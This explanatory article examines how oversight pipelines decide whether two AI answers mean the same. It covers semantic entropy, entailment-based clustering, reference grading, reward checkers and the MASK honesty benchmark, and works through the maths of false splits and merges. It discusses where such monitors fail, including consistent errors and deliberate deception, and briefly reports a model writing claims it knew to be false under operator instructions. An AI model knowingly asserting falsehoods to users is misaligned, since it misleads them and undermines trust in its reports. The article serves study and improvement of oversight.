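# Who decides that two AI answers mean the same thing, and how that verdict shapes oversight

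## Where oversight needs a verdict that two answers mean the same

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random, so its answers to the same question usually vary in wording. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of France and answers "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "London" once. A person would see that nine of the answers agree, but a program that compares characters would count three different answers, none with a majority. If the program is meant to hold back any answer the model doesn't give consistently, whether it holds back "Paris" depends on whether "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

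An *equivalence verdict* is a decision about whether two answers mean the same thing, and the *equivalence judge* is the person or system that makes it. An *oversight pipeline* is the series of steps from a model's output to a decision to accept the answer, withhold it, escalate it to a person or, during training, reward the model for it. Equivalence verdicts matter because many pipelines reach that decision only after comparing two texts for meaning. They may compare a model's answers with one another, an answer with a stored correct one, or answers to differently worded questions.

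### Why matching characters fails

The simplest test is whether two strings are identical. It counts "10 cents" and "$0.10" as different answers, an example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty methods by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026). A looser test that allows small differences can count answers with different meanings as the same. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that sometimes correctly gives the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly as KRAS G12D. Those names differ by one letter, while "Paris" and "France's capital Paris" differ by seventeen characters but mean the same thing as answers to the question above.

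Counting shared words does somewhat better on short answers. The usual score, F1, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the answer. For short phrases, Farquhar and colleagues accepted anything above 0.5. But if a question asks which country has fado as its national music, and the correct answer is recorded as "Portugal", a model that replies "'Fado' is the national music of Portugal" scores about 0.29. The reply fails despite being correct, because only one of its six counted words matches (the metric ignores "the"). For sentence-length answers, they instead had the language model GPT-4 compare meanings.

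Even for short factual answers, deciding whether two match requires conventions that a character-by-character comparison doesn't supply. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of brief factual answers, and its grading instructions include several examples. If the correct answer is "120k", then "124k" and "115k" pass but "113k" fails. A city passes without its state if the question makes the state obvious, and "1.75" passes without a unit if the question asked for metres.

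### Comparing a model's answers with one another

*UQLM* (2025), which describes a software package for scoring uncertainty, calls for checks that work at the moment of generation because people who use a chatbot rarely have the correct answer to hand. One such check is to ask the model the same question again. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question to catch *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary and so change when the model tries again. Their program groups answers that the judge rules equivalent into one *meaning cluster*, then measures how widely the answers spread across clusters.

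The measure is entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, then

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is zero when every answer falls in one group and grows as the answers spread out. With "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" as separate groups at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.94. Merge the two Paris answers and it drops to about 0.33. The proportions come from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, the paper that introduced *semantic entropy*, the entropy of a model's answers counted by meaning cluster. (They print 0.31 and 0.16 for these cases, which are the same sums divided by the number of groups.) The model's output is identical in both calculations, and a single equivalence verdict accounts for the whole difference.

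For a high score, Farquhar and colleagues propose declining to answer, warning the user, or looking the matter up with a search tool. Liang and colleagues add revising the answer, asking the user to clarify the question, and reviewing the reasoning. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* proposes flagging unreliable clinical answers for human review. A low-scoring answer goes through, even if it is wrong in the same way every time. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't address such errors.

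Amazon Web Services (AWS)'s *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a commercial safeguard that works on a related principle, but compares the output of several models instead of repeated answers from one. The safeguard turns a company's policy into logical rules, such as a rule that full-time staff with more than twelve months' service may take parental leave. In one example, an employee writes that they are full-time and have worked there for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. Several language models independently translate this exchange into logic. The confidence score is the percentage of models whose translations are semantically equivalent, and the customer sets the minimum score. If the score is above the minimum, a mathematical solver tests the translation against the rules, and AWS recommends serving valid responses and blocking or rewriting invalid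 ones. If the score is below the minimum, the system reports an ambiguous translation, and the application can ask the employee what they meant. AWS stresses that the solver's guarantee depends on the translation being correct. Agreement among the models is evidence, but not proof, that it is.

### Comparing an answer with a reference answer

During training and testing, a correct answer, called the *reference answer*, is usually available. The *correctness function* is the rule or model that marks an answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 as the correctness function, with a prompt that included the question "does the proposed answer mean the same as the expected answer?" Their experiment therefore depends on equivalence verdicts both to compute the uncertainty score and to test how good that score is.

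The usual measure of the latter is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On models released in 2023, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and plain entropy over wordings averaged 0.691. The correctness function determines which answers count as wrong. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often leave this function implicit and then compare results that rely on different ones.

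Developers use the same kind of comparison to report on new models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of factual knowledge in which a language model grades each answer. An answer is correct if it contains or is equivalent to the reference, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference or differs from it in meaning. In its example, "24.8" is correct, while "25" is only partially correct because it lacks the right level of detail. Anthropic used the public part of this test in its *System Card* (2026), the September safety and capability report on its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its net score subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones and counts abstentions as zero, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. A grader that wrongly marks a paraphrase as incorrect therefore lowers the model's total by two points, because the model loses a point instead of gaining one.

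In training, the verdict becomes a reward. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned reward before, so the equivalence judge affects what the model learns. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates the reward that the designer intends, usually for a correct final answer, from the reward that the checker gives. The two can differ because of how an answer is worded. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) shows two of its checkers judging an answer to a problem about a recursive formula. One immediately returned "Non-Correct". The other first substituted the model's formula into the reference to see whether they agreed, and the paper credits this slower checker with the accurate verdicts on complicated answers.

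Some training set-ups tell the judge to ignore differences in wording. The grading prompt in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents to decline questions they can't answer, requires an answer to be "semantically same for the question". *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact matching for one set of questions, a symbolic checker for mathematics and a language model for trivia and medicine. It uses these checkers both to assign rewards and to measure the result, so a checker's consistent mistake could be rewarded in training and then counted as success in the test. To guard against part of this, the paper has two further models re-judge the answers to questions from outside the training domain.

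### Comparing answers to reworded questions

A pipeline can also change the question and check whether the answer stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues mention rephrasing the question, a form of cross-examination, as an extension of their method. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses changed prompts to look for lies.

Each MASK item concerns one proposition, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}". One prompt pressures the model to misstate it, for example by requesting text that suits somebody's interests. Three neutral prompts cover the same proposition, and yes-or-no propositions also get two indirect questions. If the neutral answers conflict, the item counts as "no belief". If they agree and the answer under pressure contradicts them, that answer counts as a lie.

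The two texts being compared may be a press statement and a one-line reply that share hardly any words. Ren and colleagues found that asking a language model directly whether two such texts resolve the proposition the same way was unreliable. Instead, they have the model extract the value each text asserts, one text at a time, and ordinary code compares the values. On 150 examples, the result matched one computed from hand labels 86.4% of the time. Misreadings are more serious here than on a quiz because they can record a lie where there was none or miss a real one.

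Anthropic ran MASK on Mythos 5.1 with 904 prompts and found a lower honesty rate than in the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. The rate was lower because Mythos 5.1 more often wrote false claims, such as that the moon landing was fake, when the operator's standing instructions called for them. The model wrote in its reasoning that the claims were false, which is some evidence, independent of the equivalence judge, that these contradictions were real.

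### Entailment and equivalence

To turn "means the same" into something a program can test, Kuhn and colleagues borrowed an idea with a long history in linguistics. Text A *entails* text B if a reader who accepts A would conclude that B is true. *Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of texts accordingly:

- **Entailment:** "Ada owns a red bicycle" entails "Ada owns a bicycle".
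- **Neutral:** "Ada owns a bicycle" leaves open whether "Ada owns a red bicycle".
- **Contradiction:** "Ada owns a bicycle" rules out "Ada owns no bicycle".

*Two-way entailment* counts two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. One direction isn't enough, because the sentence about the red bicycle entails the one about the bicycle, yet they don't mean the same thing, since the first also gives the color. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement and entails nothing. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

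Sorting answers into clusters also assumes that sameness of meaning is an *equivalence relation*, which means it is reflexive ("Paris" means the same as "Paris"), symmetric (if "Paris" matches "It's Paris", then "It's Paris" matches "Paris") and transitive (if "Paris" matches "It's Paris", and "It's Paris" matches "France's capital Paris", then "Paris" matches "France's capital Paris"). If it is, every answer belongs to exactly one cluster, and a program only has to compare a new answer with one member of each.

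An actual judge need not behave this way. Under SimpleQA's rule for numbers, "115k" passes against a reference of "120k", but "120k" would fail against a reference of "115k", because the more precise reference requires a more precise answer. This asymmetry is harmless in grading, where one text is always the reference, but it would be a problem in clustering, where the clusters could then depend on the order in which the program processed the answers.

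Philosophers disagree about what meaning is. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "Theories of meaning are contested", but say that many of the considerations can be set aside for specific models and uses, with care when comparing very different models and contexts. Farquhar and colleagues repeat the point almost word for word. This is a reasonable way to get an experiment running, and it leaves the working definition of "same meaning" to whichever judge the experimenter picks.

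### The kinds of judge

| Judge | How it reaches a verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Compares tidied strings, numbers within a tolerance, or formulas by symbolic algebra | Exact matching in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* |
| Embedding threshold | Converts each text into a list of numbers and accepts pairs whose numbers lie close enough together | One of the options that Liang and colleagues describe |
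| Entailment model | Applies the NLI labels in both directions | DeBERTa, a comparatively small language model with NLI training, in Kuhn and colleagues |
| Language model | Reads both texts, usually with the question, and follows a written instruction | GPT-4 as grader in Farquhar and colleagues |
| Person | Reads both texts and decides | The hand labels of Ren and colleagues |

Pipelines often use several equivalence checks in sequence. For mathematics problems, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) first tries symbolic algebra, then compares cleaned-up strings, and falls back on a language model to test for semantic equivalence.

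Developers commonly check an automatic judge against people, and the raw rate of agreement can flatter it. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) provides an example, although its raters judged whether a model had abstained, not whether two answers matched. Abstentions made up 44% of the automatic judge's labels and 46% of the human labels, so chance alone would produce agreement on about half of the responses. The observed agreement of 0.89 therefore gives a kappa of 0.78. If both had labeled 90% of responses as abstentions, chance agreement would have been 0.82, and the same 0.89 would have given a kappa of only 0.39. The 86.4% that Ren and colleagues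 report is raw agreement, so interpreting it requires knowing how the labels were distributed among lies, honest answers and the rest.

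## Grouping sampled answers by two-way entailment

Semantic entropy is computed by sampling answers, grouping them by meaning and calculating the entropy. Only the grouping step uses the equivalence judge. Kuhn and colleagues published the procedure in 2023 with a small entailment model as the judge. All three then worked on the 2024 version by Farquhar and colleagues, which uses a different entropy formula, a different judge for most tasks and, for one task, a different rule for when two answers count as the same.

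### Sampling the answers

A model writes an answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. If the temperature is too low, the samples are near copies of each other, which leaves little to group. At a temperature of 1.5, Kuhn and colleagues found that many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage the model was given. They got their best results at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and didn't find the method particularly sensitive to such details.

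For each question, they sampled ten answers at that temperature and used them to compute the uncertainty score. They also sampled one answer at temperature 0.1 to stand in for the model's best answer, then tested whether the score predicted a mistake in that answer.

### Building the clusters

The grouping works through the sampled answers in order:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
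2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of an existing cluster. The judge sees each answer together with the question, and decides whether the old answer entails the new one and whether the new one entails the old one.
3. If both verdicts are "entailment", add the new answer to that cluster and go back to step 2 with the next answer.
4. Otherwise, try the next cluster. If no cluster accepts the answer, open a new one for it.

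(The pseudocode that Kuhn and colleagues printed leaves out the instruction to move on after a match. A program that followed it literally would also open a new cluster for every answer it had just placed.)

Suppose the answers arrive as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London". "Paris" opens a cluster. "It's Paris" joins it because the two entail each other as answers to the question. The program then compares "London" only with "Paris", the first answer in that cluster, and opens a second cluster. Ten answers take 9 comparisons if they all land in one cluster and 45 if they all differ, with up to two entailment checks per comparison. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer, including the extra samples.

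Comparing an answer with only one member of each cluster assumes that equivalence is transitive. Kuhn and colleagues concede that their judge sometimes accepts pairs that aren't quite equivalent, so the clusters can depend on the order of the comparisons. They inspected the outputs and noticed no problem.

### Computing the entropy

Write $x$ for the question and $s$ for an answer made of tokens $s_1, s_2, \dots$ The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum over all the answers that express it:

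$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these summed probabilities:

$$SE(x)=-\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

The three answers in the Paris example have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the judge keeps them all apart, the sum is 0.3466 + 0.3665 + 0.2303, or 0.943 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it merges the first two, the sum is 0.0948 + 0.2303, or 0.325 nats.

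In practice nobody can list every meaning a model might express, so the program has to estimate the entropy from the clusters it has found. Kuhn and colleagues did this by averaging the logarithms over the clusters:

$$SE(x)\approx-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\ln P(C_i\mid x)$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of clusters. The formula gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. On the Paris example it yields 1.304 before the merge and 1.204 after it, so a verdict that removes about two thirds of the true entropy barely moves the estimate. Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum over the observed clusters:

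$$SE(x)\approx-\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\tilde P(C_i\mid x)\,\ln \tilde P(C_i\mid x),\qquad \tilde P(C_i\mid x)=\frac{P(C_i\mid x)}{\sum_j P(C_j\mid x)}$$

This gives 0.943 and 0.325, as it should. They report that the change made results much better in practice.

A long answer has a lower probability than a short one because its probability is the product of more numbers below 1, so a wordy way of saying "Paris" would count for less than a terse one. To offset this, Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token instead of the total. The adjusted values are no longer true probabilities and can add up to more than 1, so the program rescales them using the division in the second formula. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the averaging has little theoretical justification.

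Some commercial services return only text, without token probabilities. *Discrete semantic entropy* needs nothing more than the text, because it uses the share of samples in each cluster. If $n_i$ of $M$ answers fall in cluster $i$, then

$$SE_{\text{discrete}}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\frac{n_i}{M}\ln\frac{n_i}{M}$$

Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version performed about as well as the one with probabilities. It may even do better. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), it had the higher AUROC on all eight question sets for one model.

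Counting can miss rare meanings when there are so few samples. A meaning that the model expresses one time in twenty has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten answers. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, treat the observed clusters as partial evidence about a larger set of possible meanings, and draw more samples for questions where the estimate is uncertain. They matched the accuracy of the 2024 method with 59% of its samples. Their estimator assumes the judge's clusters are correct, so it corrects for meanings missing from the sample but not for wrong verdicts.

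### Three tasks, two judges, two rules

| Task | Judge | When two answers count as the same |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and reading questions (Kuhn and colleagues) | DeBERTa-large, with training on MNLI | Each entails the other |
| Sentence-length answers (Farquhar and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 with a written prompt | Each entails the other |
| Claims from biographies (Farquhar and colleagues) | DeBERTa-large, with training on MNLI | At least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other |

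DeBERTa learned to label entailment, neutrality and contradiction from MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs, and had no special training in comparing answers to questions. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 instead: "Does Possible Answer 1 semantically entail Possible Answer 2?" The prompt also includes the question being answered and asks for one of the same three labels. They chose GPT-3.5 because its labels agreed well with those of human raters and led to good detection of confabulations.

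The biographies needed extra steps. Two biographies of the same person can differ in meaning even if the model has no uncertainty about any of the facts, because one may cover family and the other career. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims, 45 of which were wrong. For each claim, GPT-4 generated six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three times. For each question, the program clustered the three answers with the original claim and computed discrete semantic entropy, which it then averaged over the six questions.

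Here they returned to DeBERTa and relaxed the rule to require only one entailment. DeBERTa detected slightly fewer real entailments than the GPT models did, and the relaxed rule makes up for some of those misses. They also report that DeBERTa gave the highest AUROC on the training data. Choosing the judge partly by how well the final score predicts errors is a sensible way to build a detector, but the judge that does best on that measure may not be the one whose verdicts best match readers' judgments of meaning.

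Under the looser rule, the clusters can depend on the order of the answers, even if the judge makes no mistakes. "Ada owns a red bicycle" and "Ada owns a blue bicycle" each entail "Ada owns a bicycle", but neither entails the other. If "Ada owns a bicycle" comes first, both of the others join its cluster and the discrete entropy is 0. If the red bicycle sentence comes first, the blue one gets its own cluster and the entropy is 0.637. Under the strict rule, a judge that made no mistakes would put the three sentences in separate clusters whatever the order.

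Farquhar and colleagues also overrode the clusters and set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contained a string such as "unknown" or "not available". GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, and a set of refusals would otherwise look like agreement, since they all mean much the same thing.

Later work has varied the procedure further but kept the name "semantic entropy". In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), two answers match if DeBERTa gives entailment a probability above 0.5 in both directions. This is slightly stricter than taking the most likely of the three labels, since entailment can be the most likely at 0.45. The paper also divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which puts it between 0 and 1. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, keeps the two-way rule but uses a different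 entailment model. Some versions drop entailment and group answers by the similarity of their embeddings. Two published scores for semantic entropy may therefore not be comparable, because each depends on the model and rule used to group the answers.

### Results in 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested four models from Meta's OPT family, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest model's answers fell into 3.89 clusters on average when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828, slightly better than the 0.802 for an entropy that ignores meaning and adjusts for length, and the 0.79 for counting the clusters. Farquhar and colleagues later found bugs in how the 2023 code handled tokens, and think those results would otherwise have been much better.

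The 2024 experiment was larger. It crossed six models (three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct) with five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school arithmetic, which makes 30 combinations. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the reference passages that accompany some of the questions, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. The average AUROCs were:

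| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Probabilities summed by meaning cluster | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Probabilities of the wordings, without clusters | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier that learns from the model's internal state on questions with known answers | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. These scores count every wrong answer as a target, including those the model repeats consistently. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard them as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must have been a large share of the errors, because embedding regression can in principle detect other kinds of mistake and still did worse.

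### Results on newer models

The method still works on small open models, though the scores vary a lot between papers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports semantic entropy scores between 0.648 and 0.884 on trivia and medical questions for models with three or four billion parameters. The 0.884 is for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA. With the same model and question set, Ciosek and colleagues got 0.775 from the discrete version with five samples, and *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reports 0.691.

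That last result comes from a compressed copy of the model that runs on a personal device. Only 6% of its 200 answers (about twelve) counted as correct, compared with 64% in the test that produced 0.884. With so few correct answers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.499 to 0.859. A baseline that only measures overlap in wording scored 0.836, a statistical tie. It's therefore unclear whether an entailment judge is worth using on short trivia answers with a model this small.

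The results are much worse for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a far more capable model than any in the 2024 experiment. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested it on seven sets of questions and documents, several of them financial. Standard semantic entropy scored between 0.481 and 0.624, no better than chance on some of the sets. The immediate cause is that the answers end up in a single cluster. Across all four models in the study, this happened for 39% to 99% of hallucinated responses, depending on the data. A single cluster has zero entropy, so the method cannot distinguish these hallucinations from correct answers that also form a single cluster.

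But the judge probably caused part of that collapse. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by embedding similarity, with a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95 set separately for each dataset. On handwritten cheques, standard semantic entropy scored exactly 0.500, the same as a score that never varies. A measure that uses the same similarity values without cutting them into clusters scored 0.774. On financial summaries full of easily confused names, the two scores were 0.492 and 0.750. The answers evidently differed in ways that correlated with being wrong, and the threshold hid those differences. The study didn't include a two-way entailment test, so we don't know whether one would have kept those answers apart.

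Even with an entailment judge, the method performs poorly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tried DeBERTa judges of three sizes on 200 of these questions, and none gave an AUROC above about 0.51. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used the two-way rule with a newer DeBERTa and reported an AUROC of 0.58.

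Liu attributes the problem to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The raw version of Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, gave ten answers that all meant the same thing on 1.0% of the questions, and the assistant version did so on 28.5%. This rate depends on the training recipe, and was as low as 0.5% for one assistant model. It also depends on how the answers are compared. For the study's main model, comparing pairs of adjacent words put all the answers in a single cluster on 40% of questions, and comparing embeddings did so on 79%.

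### Consistency is not correctness

A model that gives the same answer ten times gets a semantic entropy of zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. No equivalence judge can fix this, because the ten answers do mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues list three kinds of failure that the method won't catch: a model may have learned false facts or bad reasoning in training, its training may not carry over to a new setting, or it may be deliberately deceiving the user. Kuhn and colleagues had already excluded deception in 2023.

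How much this matters depends on how many errors are consistent. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using the same two-way entailment test. They drew fifteen samples per question and called an error self-consistent if all the samples meant the same as the model's main answer. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that trend holds, the share of errors that semantic entropy can detect will shrink as models grow.

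On four of the models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The second range was almost bound to be low, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for having answers that fall in one cluster. It can drop below 0.5 because some correct answers vary and so get higher uncertainty scores than the errors. More informatively, detectors that don't use clusters, including classifiers that read the model's internal state, also did worse on self-consistent errors.

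Models that reason at length before answering may repeat their errors more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the rate rose from 0.379 to 0.509. The answers were numbers and multiple-choice letters that a program could match exactly, so a lenient judge can't explain the result. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which the models got fewer than half of the samples right also fell by a factor of 2.7. A user would therefore see fewer errors overall, but agreement between samples would do less to rule out the errors that remain.

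Catching consistent errors requires information beyond the spread of meanings. Token probabilities help somewhat. A score that Pawar and colleagues built from them reached between 0.560 and 0.812 on GPT-5.4. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations whose samples formed one cluster looked more certain by that score than the typical correct response.

Another option is to use a second model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a second model's internal state to a classifier for Llama 3.1 8B raised the classifier's AUROC on self-consistent errors in science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

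## How a wrong grouping changes the uncertainty score

When an equivalence judge groups sampled answers, it can put answers with the same meaning in different clusters. This is a *false split*, and it makes the model look less certain than it is. The judge can also make a *false merge*, putting answers with different meanings in one cluster, which makes the model look more certain than it is.

### Both errors in ten answers

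Suppose a model answers a question ten times and all ten answers mean "Paris", but the judge puts six of them in one cluster and four in another. Discrete semantic entropy should be 0. Instead, the program computes

$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4=0.673$$

A system that withholds every answer with a score above 0.5 would now withhold a correct answer that the model gave ten times out of ten.

The opposite error is to group answers that differ in meaning. Suppose the model answers the drug question from Farquhar and colleagues with "KRAS G12C" five times and "KRAS G12D" five times. The score should be ln 2, or 0.693, because the answers are evenly split between a right one and a wrong one. If the judge rules the two names equivalent, all ten answers go into one cluster and the score is 0. The system then lets the answer through, even though semantic entropy is meant to catch this kind of confabulation.

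How much a mistake matters depends on the size of the cluster. If the judge splits a cluster that holds a share $p$ of the answers into two parts, with fractions $q$ and $1-q$ of that cluster, the score rises by

$$p\,\bigl[-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)\bigr]$$

and a false merge of the same two parts lowers it by the same amount. If a model gives ten different answers and the judge wrongly merges two of them, the score only falls from 2.303 to 2.164, which is still very high. But if all ten answers match and the judge wrongly puts one of them in a separate cluster, the score rises from 0 to 0.325. Ten samples can't produce a smaller score above 0, so with any threshold below 0.325, a single false split is enough to cause a false alarm.

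A correct score doesn't prove that the grouping was correct, either. Suppose five of the KRAS answers are bare names, five are full sentences, and the judge groups them by format instead of by mutation. The score is still the correct 0.693, but the clusters don't reflect which mutation each answer names.

### How errors add up over many comparisons

Kuhn and colleagues checked their judge, DeBERTa, by hand. They labelled 300 samples from each of two question sets for whether the answers meant the same, and compared the labels with DeBERTa's verdicts. DeBERTa was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the main text gives 95.5% and an appendix gives 95.3%. (The appendix is probably right, since 286 correct verdicts out of 300 make 95.3% and no whole number makes 95.5%.)

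At a sampling temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense, only 61 of 100 checked verdicts were right. Depending on how many of those pairs matched in meaning, that may be no better than giving the same verdict every time. At high temperatures on CoQA, semantic entropy did worse than an entropy that ignores meaning, so the grouping step did more harm than good. None of these accuracy figures separates false splits from false merges, so we can't tell from them whether the scores were too high or too low.

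An accuracy of 92.7% per pair sounds high, but even ten matching answers require nine verdicts. If each were right with a probability of 0.927, independently of the others, the chance of getting all nine right would be

$$0.927^9\approx 0.51$$

If errors are independent, a judge that is 95.3% accurate has about a 65% chance of getting nine comparisons all right, and one that is 61% accurate has about a 1% chance. Comparing every pair among ten different answers takes 45 comparisons, and a judge that is 92.7% accurate has only about a 3% chance of getting them all right.

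Real errors aren't independent, though. DeBERTa gives the same verdict whenever it gets the same two texts, and models often repeat themselves on short questions. If a model writes "Paris" six times and "It's Paris" four times, the judge only has to decide whether those two wordings match. The chance of a perfect grouping is then closer to 93% than to 51%. But if the judge gets that comparison wrong, all four "It's Paris" answers are split off, and the score is 0.673 instead of the 0.325 that an isolated error would cause. For a given accuracy per pair, correlated errors therefore affect fewer questions but distort the score more on each one.

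### When the order of the answers matters

Comparing each new answer with only the first member of a cluster is safe if the judge is transitive, but a judge with some tolerance for small differences usually isn't. Imagine a judge that accepts two numbers as equivalent if they differ by no more than 5, and three answers:

- A: "about 100"
- B: "about 104"
- C: "about 108"

Answer A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. If the answers arrive in the order A, B, C, A opens a cluster, B joins it, and C opens a second one because it doesn't match A. The discrete entropy is 0.637. If they arrive in the order B, A, C, B opens a cluster and both A and C join it because they match B. With only one cluster, the entropy is 0.

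The same thing can happen with ten samples. If the model gives answer A four times, B twice and C four times, the score depends on which answer comes first. If B comes first, which happens in 20% of random orders, all ten answers join one cluster and the score is 0. Otherwise they form clusters of six and four, and the score is 0.673. The order of independent samples carries no information about the model's uncertainty, so the score here depends partly on chance.

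Comparing every pair would make the result independent of the order, but the program would still need a rule for cases like this, because no set of clusters agrees with all three verdicts. It could merge answers linked by a chain of matches, which puts A and C together against the judge's verdict. Or it could require all members of a cluster to match one another, and then it has to put B with either A or C.

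How often this happens in practice is unclear. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) give order dependence as one reason to abandon hard clusters, but they don't measure how often it changes a score.

### Scores that avoid a yes-or-no verdict

An entailment model outputs a probability as well as a label, but the clustering procedure discards most of that information. Several methods instead use the degree of similarity directly.

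One of them computes a graded count of meanings from a network of answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe how it works. Each pair of answers gets a weight $w_{ij}$, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. The weights form a matrix $W$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the sum of each row of $W$. The program computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the normalized Laplacian $L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$, a standard matrix for finding groups in a network, and then

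$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_i)$$

If every weight is 0 or 1 and the answers form clean clusters, $L$ has one eigenvalue of 0 for each cluster and the rest equal 1, so $U$ is the number of clusters. For weights between 0 and 1, $U$ changes smoothly. Take two groups of five answers, with a weight of 1 within each group and $s$ between the groups. Then $U=2/(1+s)$, which is 2 when the groups have nothing in common ($s=0$) and 1 when they are the same ($s=1$).

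The graded count's advantage shows up near the cut-off. With a hard threshold of 0.5, a change in $s$ from 0.49 to 0.51 drops the discrete entropy from 0.693 to 0, while the graded count moves only from 1.34 to 1.32. But if the judge wrongly gives KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D a similarity of 0.98, the count is 1.01 and the confabulation still goes unnoticed. The formula has no threshold, but the count depends on how the entailment model scales its probabilities, and somebody still has to decide which count should trigger a warning.

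*Kernel language entropy* also works with eigenvalues. It turns the similarities into a kernel (a similarity matrix with no negative eigenvalues), scales the kernel so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and applies the usual entropy formula to them. If the kernel were the similarity matrix from the example above, the nonzero eigenvalues would be $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy would fall from 0.693 at $s=0$ to 0.562 at $s=0.5$ and 0 at $s=1$. The method actually uses more elaborate kernels, with settings that control how far similarity spreads through the network. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) criticizes these kernels for making the result hard to interpret.

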